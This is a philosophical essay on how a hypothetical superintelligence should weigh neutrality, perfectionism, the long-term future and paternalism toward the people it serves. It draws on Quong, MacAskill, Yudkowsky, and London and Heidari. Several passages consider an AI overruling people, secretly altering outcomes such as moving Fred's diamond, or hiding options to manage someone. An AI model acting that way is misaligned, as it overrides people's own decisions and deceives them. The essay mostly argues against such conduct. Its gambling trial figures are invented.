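Collis Tahzib, who is sympathetic to moderate perfectionism, objects that its defenders haven't explained when a judgement is beyond reasonable dispute. A superintelligence could survey the whole world more easily than philosophers could, but a survey would show only what people accept, and somebody would still have to decide whose rejections were reasonable. This leaves some uncertainty about borderline items on the list, but little about the central ones. Chan's is the hardest perfectionist position to resist, because hardly anyone would object to public support for places where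 people can make friends.

### Disagreement about justice

Critics of neutrality argue that if disagreement about the good stops a system from favouring prayer, then disagreement about justice should stop it from taxing large fortunes. This asymmetry objection is a serious problem for a designer who would let a superintelligence enforce disputed rules about property but forbid it to act on disputed views about how to live.

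*The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* (Fowler and Stemplowska, 2014) describes the possible answers to the asymmetry objection. One is to deny that reasonable people disagree about justice, but Quong rejects this because they disagree about issues such as abortion. He even grants that people sometimes agree more about the good than about justice, since few doubt that heavy drinking is harmful. Another is to apply Gaus's standard to laws about justice as well. Quong thinks this would leave only principles too abstract to guide a government, such as "all must have their fair share".

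Quong answers by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. In one example, Tony and Sara disagree about whether a government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. Tony appeals to religious freedom and Sara to equal opportunity. Each accepts that the other's value matters, but they disagree about how much weight it should have in this case. Quong calls this a justificatory disagreement, because they share premises they can use to judge each other's arguments. In another example, Mike opposes recreational drugs because of God's word, while Sara is an atheist who believes that morality concerns only how people treat one another. This disagreement is foundational, because they have no common standard for judging each other's arguments.

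By Quong's definition, reasonable people regard citizens as free and equal and society as a fair system of cooperation. Their disputes about justice therefore always take place within a shared framework, while their disputes about the good often don't. If Tony's side wins a fair vote, he can tell Sara that the law rests on a value she holds herself. Mike can't tell her this about his law, and in Quong's view a vote wouldn't make it legitimate, because people can agree on a procedure without having reasons for the law that everyone can accept.

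Two citizens who disagree about whether the surfer at Malibu deserves an income can both appeal to fairness, but an abbot and an atheist who disagree about the value of prayer may have no shared standard to appeal to. A superintelligence might sharpen this contrast, because it could help the citizens find errors in their reasoning and perhaps reach agreement, but it would have fewer shared premises to build on with the abbot and the atheist.

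Fowler and Stemplowska object that Quong doesn't make clear how much people must share for their disagreement to count as justificatory rather than foundational. Suppose Alice thinks privacy at work is an important value and Rob thinks it isn't a value at all, though both believe in freedom and equality. If sharing those general values is enough, their disagreement is justificatory. But then nobody can tell Rob that a privacy law rests on a value he holds. People who share general values but follow different religions could also ask to settle their religious differences by a vote. If Alice and Rob must share every specific value, their disagreement is foundational, and so are many other ordinary disputes about justice.

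Quong's principle of legitimacy depends on reciprocity, the commitment to fair terms, and *A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection* argues that people can reasonably disagree about that commitment. Billingham points out that a perfectionist could copy Quong's method by defining reasonable citizens as people who accept certain judgements about the good. Her policies would then also be acceptable to all reasonable citizens. Billingham finds nothing in Quong's arguments that shows why his definition is better than the perfectionist's.

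These criticisms succeed against the claim that disagreement alone requires neutrality, but a more practical difference between justice and the good remains. A society needs some rule about who inherits a house, even if people disagree about it, because two families can't both own it. It doesn't need a single view about prayer, because the abbot and the atheist can live next door to each other. A superintelligence that runs institutions therefore has to take sides on justice but can often avoid taking sides on the good. It can't always do so, since a public school has to teach some subjects and leave out others.

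### Coercion, subsidies and steering

Hurka regards coercion as a clumsy way to improve lives, since nobody can force two people to be friends. Raz allowed coercion only to prevent harm, including harm to the person coerced. He thought the state should not threaten people with prison for bad choices that harm nobody, because prison takes away their good options along with their bad ones.

Quong notices that this argument depends on coercion being clumsy. He imagines a government that uses hypnosis to stop people from thinking about worthless activities, such as watching Michael Bay's films. Hypnosis threatens nobody and leaves every good option open, but using it this way would be shocking. A superintelligence could probably do something similar. Raz can reply, correctly, that hypnosis is manipulation and violates people's independence. Quong answers that subsidies do the same.

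Subsidies and hypnosis seem different enough for Raz to accept subsidies and reject hypnosis. A person who hears that theatre tickets are half price can consider the offer and stay at home, but hypnosis gives her nothing to consider. A designer should therefore forbid methods that bypass people's judgement, however good the result, rather than rely on such methods being crude.

Bans are harder to classify. Closing off a worthless activity doesn't make anyone take up another that she sees no value in, so a ban can respect the principle that nothing improves a person's life unless she endorses it. A ban on a dangerous drug might save many people from ruin and frustrate only a few. Ronald Dworkin objected that life is partly a challenge, and that other people don't improve the challenge by narrowing it in advance, but his objection is more persuasive against a ban on bad novels than against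 a ban on heroin.

Mang points out that even a subsidy is indirectly coercive, because taxpayers can't refuse to pay for it. If machines produced most of a society's wealth and nobody had a prior claim to it, a superintelligence could support worthwhile activities without this coercion. Perfectionism of this kind would work entirely through institutions and resources. The table shows how perfectionism is independent of the choice between provision and guidance.

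| | Takes no view on which lives are better | Favours lives it considers better |
|---|---|---|
| Works through institutions and resources | An equal income for everyone | A standing grant for any group that keeps a worthwhile art alive |
| Works on a particular person's choice | A warning to Carla that she is about to break her own spending limit | A message urging Ben to leave his order and study medicine |

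The grant can meet all four criteria for a background condition, but it is not neutral, since the system has to decide which arts are worthwhile. Limiting a superintelligence to institutions and resources therefore doesn't settle whether it should be neutral. A designer who wants neutrality can still allow guidance such as the warning to Carla, which relies on her own aims and doesn't rank ways of life.

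Wall proposes a limited form of neutrality that perfectionists could accept. If reason can't rank two ideals of life, and both have followers in a society, then a state that promotes the good should support them even-handedly. A superintelligence following this principle would treat monks and nurses alike if neither life were better, but it could give both more help than it gave to people who collect washing powders. Liberals and perfectionists would then disagree only about ways of life that reason shows to be worse. How many of these there are would depend on what the superintelligence found. If it could rank almost all ways of life, Wall's principle would offer little protection.

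### Building values into institutions

*Full-Stack Alignment* applies some of these ideas to AI and the institutions around it. Edelman and colleagues argue that existing institutions lose information about what people care about. For example, a person wants meaningful connection, but a social media platform records how often she logs in, and the market responds only to the platform's revenue. They propose "thick models of value", which would record the reasons behind people's choices and separate lasting values from habits, fads and addictions.

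Proponents of thick models of value say that these models can be used without imposing one vision of a good life. They compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say. One example they give is a method that Klingefjord and colleagues tested on Americans. In interviews with a language model, participants considered questions such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began with a firm answer from the Bible. When they reflected on what mattered in the choice, they named things such as whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values it would be wiser to follow in particular situations. In a representative sample, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value had not won.

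This resembles Chan's approach, since people who disagree about abortion can agree that it is good to have someone wise to talk to. But the grammar is less neutral than it sounds, because the method counts something as a value only if a person cares about it for its own sake. Edelman and colleagues give acquiring wealth as an example of what it should exclude. If a man thinks getting rich is the point of life, the system would classify his highest aim as a mere means. Most people would probably say he is mistaken, but that is a judgement about the good.

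Their economic proposals go further. One would tax activities that harm people, such as making addictive products, at a higher rate. Another would create AI intermediaries that bargain for large groups of consumers and pay companies for contributing to customers' flourishing, as measured by the customers' own values. A gym would earn money when its members stayed healthy, not when they paid for memberships they never used.

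Both proposals work through institutions. The tax could easily meet the four criteria, but payment for flourishing is riskier. A gym that earns more when its members are healthier has a reason to turn away people like Ana, whose health may be harder to improve, and to pester the rest to exercise. The intermediary could forbid this in its contracts or pay the gym for providing things like accessible equipment and good teachers. But if it paid only for what the gym provided, it would learn less about whether anyone had benefited.

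## Weighing the value that free choice might forfeit

Perfectionists worry that a neutral system would let people lead worse lives than they could. A similar worry applies to the future as a whole. Everyone might be free, rich and content while the world contained only a small part of the good it could have. In that case, a superintelligence that provided institutions and resources and left the rest to people would let most of that good be lost.

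### How a pleasant future could fall short

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), an essay series partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, gives the fullest version of this argument. It compares raising the chance that humanity survives this century with raising the value of the future if it does. To illustrate, MacAskill assumes an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would then add 2% of the best feasible value (20% of 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% of the missing 90%), which is 36 times as much. His own estimate is that the average surviving future would be 5–10% as good as the best feasible one.

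On this scale, extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future, which humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, counts as 1. A future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a peaceful and prosperous world that most people would value highly could have a serious flaw that its inhabitants never noticed. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, who are free to do almost anything that harms nobody, on an Earth where nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. If adding happy people makes the world better, a society that stayed near one star would forfeit almost all the value it could have created. If digital minds can be happy or unhappy, people might own billions of them and give them much worse lives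 than they could have had. If pleasure is all that matters, lives full of effort and friendship waste resources that could have produced bliss, but if knowledge and friendship matter too, a universe of blissful machines would be nearly worthless.

One flaw could matter this much if the value of the future is the product of several factors rather than their sum. For example, suppose there are five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety, the treatment of digital minds and the use of space, each scored from 0 to 1. If each is at half its best level, the future has 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%, of the best possible value.

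| Scores on the five factors | Value if we average them | Value if we multiply them |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 50% | 3% |
| Four at 1 and one at 0.5 | 90% | 50% |
| Four at 1 and one at 0.03 | 81% | 3% |
| All at 0.87 | 87% | 50% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's own model draws each factor at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future again scores about 0.03. Slightly more than half of futures score below 0.01, and one in a thousand scores 0.48 or higher.

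These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Two factors would give an average of 25%, and ten would give 0.1%. The results also assume that the factors are independent. If all five rose and fell together, the average would be about 17%. They probably would move together to some extent, because a society that argues well about animals is likely to argue well about digital minds too. The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. It explains well how a pleasant world could miss most of the value that is possible, but it is weak evidence that this would happen.

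### Which theories of value imply this

Some theories of value are unbounded, meaning they set no limit on how much good there could be. On the most plausible of these, twice the resources can produce twice the value. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. To achieve most of what is possible, people would also have to use those galaxies in almost exactly the best way, because the best uses of resources are probably far better than ordinary ones.

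MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most bounded theories, which set a ceiling on value, are demanding too, even though a ceiling seems to make it easier for the common-sense utopia to achieve most of the possible value. The table shows what each kind requires for a future to have at least half the value of the best feasible one.

| Theory | What the future needs |
|---|---|
| Unbounded, with value in proportion to resources | Nearly all reachable resources, in nearly the best use |
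| A ceiling on the value of the whole universe | The same in practice, because humanity can change only a tiny part of the total |
| A low ceiling on what humanity adds, with good and bad scored separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| A low ceiling on what humanity adds, after subtracting bad from good | A reasonably good civilisation |

The third theory is demanding because of scale. If a civilisation spans 10²² stars and one part in 10²² of it is bad, it contains a whole star system of misery. If one happy star system is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, that misery would cancel half of the good.

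Only the fourth theory is easy to satisfy, and it has a strange consequence. If good and bad cancelled exactly across millions of galaxies, so that the whole was worth no more than extinction, adding one happy solar system would be enough to make it a mostly great future. But the unbounded theory also has a strange consequence. It implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The fourth theory therefore deserves more credit than MacAskill and Moorhouse give it.

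They also set aside theories on which some futures can't be ranked, even as equals. Anyone who thinks a monk's life and a botanist's can't be ranked may think the same of a world of monks and a world of botanists. The claim that free people would miss most of the value would then be hard even to state.

MacAskill has since proposed his own bounded theory, developed with Christian Tarsney, in *The Saturation View* (2026), from Forethought, the research organisation where he works. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with MacAskill, the theory holds that each further copy of the same kind of life adds less value than the last, so the best future contains a rich variety of experiences. This makes free choice more useful, since people left to themselves tend to live differently, though they might still all choose the same few pleasures.

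### Whether free people would get there anyway

A narrow target would be less worrying if people were going to aim at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would come to share the correct moral view and act on it, even with superintelligent advice. People agree today about health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people who want bliss will want a different world from people who want wisdom. If there is an objective moral truth, it may seem so alien that nobody who learns it is motivated to act on it. If there isn't one, people who start with different moral views have little reason to reach the same detailed conclusions.

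Abundance might make people more generous, since they can spend only so much on themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6%.

Trade is more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Likewise, a few people who cared about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat them well, if good treatment was cheap to provide. But trade achieves little when two groups both want every galaxy for different purposes.

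Trade also brings the risk of threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over their resources. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats, and a unit of bad outweighed 100 units of good, the good produced with the other 99% would not make up for the harm.

Even generous people may fail to pay for what they value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies this to goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Suppose each of a million people values a dollar spent on ending poverty at a tenth of a cent. Each would rather keep her dollar than give it alone, but if all of them gave a dollar, each would get something she valued at $1,000.

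A superintelligence could help with all this without telling anyone what to value. It could enforce contracts, forbid threats and let people make binding agreements to give if others do. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that it may be hard to define threats in law, and that a majority could ban the things a minority values most.

### What restraint could cost

If the target is narrow, people choosing freely will probably miss it, and the system knows where it is, then a modest system that leaves people to their own ends could forfeit more than nine-tenths of the achievable value. People living in that future might have no complaints, and so would never correct the loss.

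This challenge assumes that there is a single best outcome for the system to know. If what is best depends on what each person would want after reflection, there may be billions of best outcomes. A system that steered everyone toward one of them would serve some people's ideals at the expense of others'. The challenge is therefore strongest if moral truth is objective and the system can discover it.

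Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, proposes a way to avoid choosing between a fixed ideal and no direction. A viatopia is an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like. MacAskill compares it to educating a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do. His provisional list of requirements includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, peace and a very low risk of catastrophe, which he calls societal primary goods, after Rawls. It also includes keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win. In the interview with Wiblin, he compared this to the convention that wrote the US constitution, which settled how decisions would be made and left room for experiment.

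A system that provided institutions and resources could supply nearly everything on this list, but a viatopia is less neutral than it looks. Encouraging everyone to question their values would suit Dina but not the elders of her settlement. The standard is also demanding, since the annotated version of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Nozick's framework of many communities, which the notes mention as a possible viatopia, would qualify only if free movement between communities led to good outcomes.

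MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier proposed the long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and works out what the best society would be. MacAskill now treats it as one possible form of viatopia. He adds that it might not take many years, because superintelligence could do so much thinking so quickly. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people may not accept conclusions that they would have reached after a million years of thought, and compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. Even if a superintelligence finished the reflection quickly, people might still need generations to make up their own minds.

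Moral uncertainty is another reason to keep options open, though it doesn't clearly favour a pleasant, modest world. One way to handle the uncertainty is to average across moral theories, treating the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on each. Suppose three theories are equally likely to be true, and an unbounded one values the common-sense utopia at 0.0001 while two bounded ones value it at 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so the common-sense utopia seems to be worth more than half of the best feasible future. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this equal treatment implausible, because the discovery in the 1920s that the universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought would have cut the unbounded theory's influence over familiar choices to less than a billionth of what it had been. They prefer methods that give the unbounded theory more influence,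 but they reach no firm conclusion.

### What a better future permits

A liberal could accept all of these figures and still deny that the system should be allowed to steer people, because a future can be better without anyone having the right to push others into it. MacAskill agrees that this is a separate question. The essays don't assume that people should always do whatever has the best results. According to their notes, someone might hope a gamble pays off and still think it wrong to take it on other people's behalf.

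Another version of the reply holds that the way people reach a future affects how good it is. The notes in Forethought's essay define an outcome as the whole history of a society, so one can deny that a future imposed by a benevolent dictator could ever be near-best. On this version, steering people would destroy some of the value it was meant to secure. The first version protects free choice more reliably because it accepts that freedom may lead to a less valuable future. Under the second, anyone who gives the process only limited weight could let the value of billions of galaxies outweigh it.

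Some of the losses that MacAskill describes would have victims. If digital minds can suffer, mistreating them is an injustice, and a system that secured fair institutions would have to prevent it whatever their owners wanted. But on most liberal views, nobody is wronged when people decide not to create a trillion more happy people, and the liberal reply is strong for such losses without victims. It offers little help with galaxies that nobody owns, because somebody has to write the rules for them, and reserving or dividing them need not direct anyone's life.

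### Claims and destinations

Institutions can be justified by what people are entitled to or by the outcomes the institutions lead to. Dina is entitled to learn her rights even if nothing good for humanity comes of it. In a viatopia, her education matters because people who know more are more likely to find a better future. Both justifications support peace, abundance and free speech, but they can support different choices in cases like Dina's.

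| Question | If people's claims justify the institution | If its destination justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| How long should major laws last? | Basic liberties are permanent, and citizens may change the rest | All of them expire after a set period unless people renew them |
| Who gets distant galaxies? | Everyone has a fair share, including later generations | Nobody, until people know more, and then whoever would use them best |
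| Must adults reflect on their values? | No, but everyone has the chance to | Perhaps, if the gain is large enough |
| How should votes count? | Equally, because everyone is owed an equal say | In whatever way lets the best arguments win |

Some policies can be supported both by our uncertainty and by people's claim to govern themselves. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people reauthorise them, for example after 20 years, because nobody yet knows enough to settle matters such as the rights of AIs. It also quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living generation.

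Suppose a compulsory year of moral reflection for every adult would raise the average value of surviving futures from 8% to 9%. With an 80% chance of survival, that would be worth as much as raising the chance of survival to 90%. Someone who judged institutions only by their results would find it very hard to reject this policy. But nobody has a claim that Ben spend a year re-examining his vows. An optional paid year would respect his claims but lose some of the benefit.

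The gap would widen as the system learned more. While nobody knows which future is best, free debate is a good way to look for it. If the superintelligence learned which one is best, that reason for protecting debate would weaken, but people would have just as strong a claim to speak and decide for themselves. A designer should therefore base people's liberties on their claims, and let the system consider the long-term future only when choosing among arrangements that respect those claims equally well. Keeping distant galaxies unowned for a century could meet that condition, since it would take very little from anyone now alive.

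## Deciding when to advise, warn or overrule

A system that respects people's liberties still has to decide what to do when someone is about to make a mistake. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto a bridge that you know is unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought you could pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought you should just warn him, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children, and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

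Mill's position is a form of soft paternalism, which allows interference only when a person doesn't know what he is doing or isn't acting voluntarily. If the man understands the danger and freely decides to cross, a soft paternalist lets him, while a hard paternalist would sometimes still stop him.

A superintelligence would seldom need to physically stop someone from crossing an unsafe bridge, since it could nearly always warn them in time. It would also know much more about the danger, perhaps even that the bridge would collapse at their fourth step. Almost anyone would turn back on learning that, but knowing the outcome would not settle most personal choices so easily. A woman who knew for certain that her marriage would last six years and end badly might still want to marry for the sake of those years.

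### What Fred asks for and what he wants

Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls taking box A Fred's decision and having box B his volition, because Fred would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was.

A helper who knows this could advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, or hand him B. He could also destroy A, secretly move the diamond into A, or let Fred make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

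Opening the boxes seems best, because Fred gets the diamond and knows why. If the system secretly moved the diamond to the box he asked for, he would get it whichever box he chose, so his choice would make no difference, as with the $250 gift. He would also come away trusting his guesses more than he should. A system trying to avoid arguments might still move the diamond, since Fred would get both the box he asked for and the diamond.

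Fred's case is easy because he would agree at once if told the facts. Yudkowsky calls this a short distance between what a person decides and what they would want. At a medium distance, the person would need a long education before they agreed. At a long distance, their present self couldn't understand what their wiser self wanted. Carla's wish to stop gambling is a short-distance case, since she expresses it most mornings. The woman who plays a puzzle game all day and would flourish as a botanist is probably a medium-distance case.

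Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, a helpful person should extrapolate what someone wants only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are bad at working out what others would want and too inclined to meddle in others' lives for their own good.

Neither reason applies to an aligned superintelligence, and Yudkowsky doesn't extend the rule to one. He imagines giving Fred a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous but grants it anyway when Fred orders it to stop talking back. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving him the genie and shooting him.

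This is a good argument against a system that grants every wish, but it doesn't justify a system that overrules people. The genie could refuse. Fred would then be no worse off than if he had never found the bottle, and he could still pursue his wish himself. Similarly, a superintelligence could refuse to place Carla's bets or lend her money to gamble, but still leave her free to bet. Refusing becomes a kind of control only if people depend on the system for nearly everything, so the system should not refuse people the income and services everyone is entitled to.

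Yudkowsky gives an example of why it should take more agreement to steer humanity into a future than to keep it out of one. In his example, our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. The same asymmetry makes sense for individuals, so the system should need less evidence to warn Ben that his abbot is stealing from the order than to urge him to become a doctor.

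### When interference is justified

In a more ordinary example from London and Heidari, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he says goodbye and steps onto a downtown train. The other grabs his hand and drags him off. He is annoyed until his friend tells him it was the wrong train.

They argue that interfering with a competent adult for his own good is justified only if four conditions hold:

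1. The helper knows what the person would choose if he could make an informed and considered choice by his own values.
2. The person doesn't know some fact that would change his choice.
3. The helper can't tell him in the circumstances.
4. The burden on him doesn't outweigh the risk of missing what he would have chosen.

The friend on the platform meets all four conditions, but he would have failed the fourth if he had stopped the whole train or injured the traveller. London and Heidari expect such cases to be rare, partly because helpers will often be wrong about what other people value.

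A superintelligence would make that mistake less often and could find gentler ways to intervene, so it would meet the first and fourth conditions more easily than people do. But the third would be much harder to meet, because it could speak to anyone at any moment and so could usually explain before acting. It would have to act first only when there were only seconds to act, as in a car crash, or when the person was unconscious or too drunk to follow. A more capable system would therefore be justified in acting paternalistically less often than a human friend would.

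The first condition can also fail when the system knows everything about a person. London and Heidari score a life separately on each of a person's aims, without assuming that she can rank every life on a single scale. One life is better than another by her own values only if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. Suppose the nurse cares about security and self-expression. Nursing scores 8 and 3, painting 3 and 8, and telephone sales 2 on both. Sales is worse than either of the others, but neither nursing nor painting is better than the other. The system could know these scores and still not know which of those two she would choose, because her values don't settle it until she decides. It could reasonably warn her about the sales job, but it would have no basis for steering her toward nursing rather than painting, or the reverse.

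Carla's case fails the second condition. At midnight, she knows the odds and how much she lost last week, so missing information doesn't explain her behaviour. London and Heidari discuss a similar case, of someone who knows that he sends regrettable messages when drunk. Before going out, he installs software that blocks his messages unless he can solve simple maths problems. They consider the block justified because he set it up himself to prevent behaviour he could foresee, and because it is limited in duration and scope. In cases like these, the person's earlier decision, much more than any ignorance, justifies the interference.

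The conditions don't support hard paternalism. Someone who climbs steep mountains without safety equipment, knows the risk and values the climb more than a long life meets neither the first condition nor the second. London and Heidari allow that society can reasonably take steps to prohibit some very dangerous activities, but a ban imposed for the climbers' own good has to meet the same conditions, and for a climber like this one it wouldn't.

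### Six steps of guidance

The table lists the ways a system could guide someone, in order from weakest to strongest. Each needs a better justification than the one above it.

| Step | What would justify it | How misuse would show | What Carla would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | She asked | Answers that leave out options she would want to know about | The odds, and her losses last month |
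| Advice on request | She asked what to do | She can no longer decide without asking | A frank opinion on closing her account |
| Unrequested warning | A serious loss that she would want to hear about | Frequent or repeated warnings, or warnings about matters of taste | One message when she is about to break her own spending limit |
| Default or nudge | It suits most people, everyone knows about it, and it is easy to refuse | Versions tailored to each person, or a slow way out | A $50 daily limit on every new betting account, which anyone can change |
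| Enforcing an earlier commitment | She made it calmly, for a fixed time and purpose | Locks that spread, or renew without her | A betting freeze that holds at midnight |
| Overruling | All four of London and Heidari's conditions | The system could have explained first but didn't | A payment to a fraudster, held until she is sober |

Even the first step can be misused. London and Heidari describe how someone can deceive a person by hiding an option from her, misrepresenting her resources or abilities so that the option seems out of reach, or making it look less valuable than it is. A system could hide an option without lying. If Carla asked how to spend her evenings and the system never mentioned the casino, she might be better off, but the system would be managing her. It should also tell her about the casino if she asks what is open.

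Advice can make people dependent even when it is good. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest testing whether help is a scaffold or a crutch by checking whether the person can later do the task alone. This standard is strict for tasks like tax returns, which few people would need to do themselves in a world of abundance. It matters more for decisions about one's own life. For example, the system could help Carla work out what she wants from her evenings before giving its opinion.

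Laukkonen and colleagues also warn that a system that always seems certain becomes an authority, and they want AI to show uncertainty so that moral responsibility stays with people. But a superintelligence would often be dishonest if it pretended to be unsure. It could instead state the facts as confidently as the evidence warrants and let Carla decide how much they matter. For example, it could tell her that she will probably lose $300 tonight and leave her to judge whether an exciting evening is worth that much.

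Unrequested warnings are harder to limit, because a system that warned whenever a warning did more good than harm would warn far too often. Suppose each warning causes Carla 50 cents' worth of annoyance and she heeds half of them. A warning would then be worth giving whenever her choice would cost her more than $1. A system that foresaw every overpriced lunch and forgotten umbrella might find a dozen such choices a day, or more than 4,000 a year, and with that many warnings she would soon stop watching out for herself. With a threshold of $1,000, she might get a few warnings a year. People should be able to set their own threshold and exclude whole subjects, such as their love lives.

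Some defaults are unavoidable, since a betting account must start either with a limit or without one. But, as with the nurse's automatically renewing contract, the system should set one limit for everyone rather than calculate a limit just high enough that Carla never bothers to change it. It would be a sign of misuse if people who understood and disliked the default kept it because changing it took an hour.

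Enforcing Carla's earlier commitment means overruling what she wants now. London and Heidari separate a person's considered values from passing desires, which favours her choice of the freeze at breakfast over her wish to lift it at midnight. But her morning choice isn't always right. She might be repeating what her family wants to hear, and betting might be the one thing she truly enjoys. Yudkowsky uses the word "muddle" for wishes that defeat themselves, like those of a man who wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't get it. Carla protests if the freeze stays and regrets it if the freeze is lifted, so her midnight wishes alone aren't enough to decide what to do.

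If the system wrongly keeps the lock closed, she misses an evening's betting, but if it wrongly opens the lock, she may lose her savings. That is a good reason to keep it closed for the rest of the month, though not for longer. After that, she should have to renew the lock herself, and if she calmly lets it lapse several times, the system should accept that she has changed her mind. The lock should also cover only what she named, because she never committed to anything more. The system should not, for example, extend it to her bank account to stop her from buying lottery tickets in a shop.

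A superintelligence should stop overruling a person as soon as she can decide for herself again. The traveller on the platform calmed down when he learned one fact, which he could check on the train's sign. After any intervention, a superintelligence should likewise have to give a short explanation that the person or someone she trusts can verify. If Carla needed a week of conversations with the system before she accepted that it had been right to hold her payment, her acceptance would show little except how persuasive the system was.

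### Children

These conditions, like London and Heidari's model, apply only to competent adults. A helper can't ask what a four-year-old would choose by her considered values, because she has hardly any yet and her upbringing will help to create them. Yudkowsky likewise says that society recognises parents and children as an exception to his rule about friends, and he calls such exceptions dangerous.

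A system can't just give a child resources and leave her to form her own aims, because whoever talks to her, comforts her and tells her stories will influence what she cares about. If the system stayed out, her parents, friends and the entertainment she came across would still influence her. The practical question is who should have this influence and what limits it needs.

There is a strong case for leaving most of the work of raising children to parents and teachers, even though a superintelligence would probably be better at explaining fractions and calming tantrums. Parents differ, but if the same system raised every child, it would shape a whole generation's aims, and nobody raised differently would be left to notice what the system got wrong. The system could support parents with money, time and answers to their questions, and protect children from violence, neglect and the kind of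 deception that Dina grew up with.

The steps of guidance also run in the opposite direction for children. A parent starts by overruling a toddler who runs toward the road, moves on to rules and defaults, and ends by giving advice that a seventeen-year-old is free to ignore. The child has to practise making decisions along the way, and must sometimes get them wrong. Letting Fred open the empty box to teach him to be careful seems cold because he is an adult who could just be told. It makes more sense to let a ten-year-old spend all her pocket money on Monday and have none left by Friday. A system that prevented every such loss would spare her distress at ten, but she might reach eighteen without ever having made a decision that mattered.

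A child's later approval of the system's guidance would be weak evidence that the guidance was good, because almost any successful upbringing produces adults who approve of it. A better test is whether she can understand other ways of living and has the skills to adopt one, including ways her parents and the system would not have chosen for her.

Children will also ask the system questions directly. If a seven-year-old from a religious family asks whether God exists, the system could say what different people believe and suggest that she talk to her parents. If she asks whether dinosaurs existed, it should say yes, whatever her parents think. This would offend some families, but children need accurate facts to form their own views.

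### Testing whether guidance adds anything to resources

Some disagreements about guidance are empirical. People with enough money and time may work out for themselves how to live, or resources may do little for someone like Carla until she also gets advice. An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to get money, guidance, both or neither.

The table gives invented results for such an experiment with compulsive gamblers. It shows the share of each group still gambling heavily after a year.

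| | No guidance | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **No money** | 60% | 50% |
| **Money** | 62% | 35% |

Guidance reduces heavy gambling by 10 percentage points among people without the money and by 27 points among people with it. Money alone slightly increases heavy gambling. If the researchers had compared only the group that got both with the group that got neither, they would have found a 25-point fall without knowing what caused it. These results would show that provision alone failed these gamblers, but not that anyone should guide them without their consent.

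Even a clear trial result would be hard to apply to a superintelligence. In a trial among poor people, money may help because it pays for food and rent, which everyone would already have in a world of abundance. Guidance may help because it makes a small grant go further, which would matter less if the grant were large. The guides in most trials would also be humans whom participants meet once a week and can ignore. A superintelligence would be available all day and far more convincing, so it might do much more good but also weaken people's judgement much more.

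A trial would also need to run for more than a year, which is long enough to see whether people gamble less but not whether they have lost the habit of deciding for themselves. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that existing tests of whether AI supports flourishing mostly consist of single questions and answers, and they call for long studies that track people's autonomy, skills and resilience. A good design would also withdraw the guidance after a few years and see how people managed without it. But a trial of a few thousand people could not show what happens when everyone has the same guide, because the participants would still live among people who had worked things out for themselves.

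### Guidance that people authorise

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI developers have concentrated too much on preventing harm. A model can follow every safety rule and still flatter people, or give them quick answers when they wanted to understand something. They compare this focus on harm to psychology, which spent most of the twentieth century studying illness before it paid much attention to what makes lives go well. Their proposal, positive alignment, would keep the safety rules and add active support for flourishing, in a form that users and communities shape.

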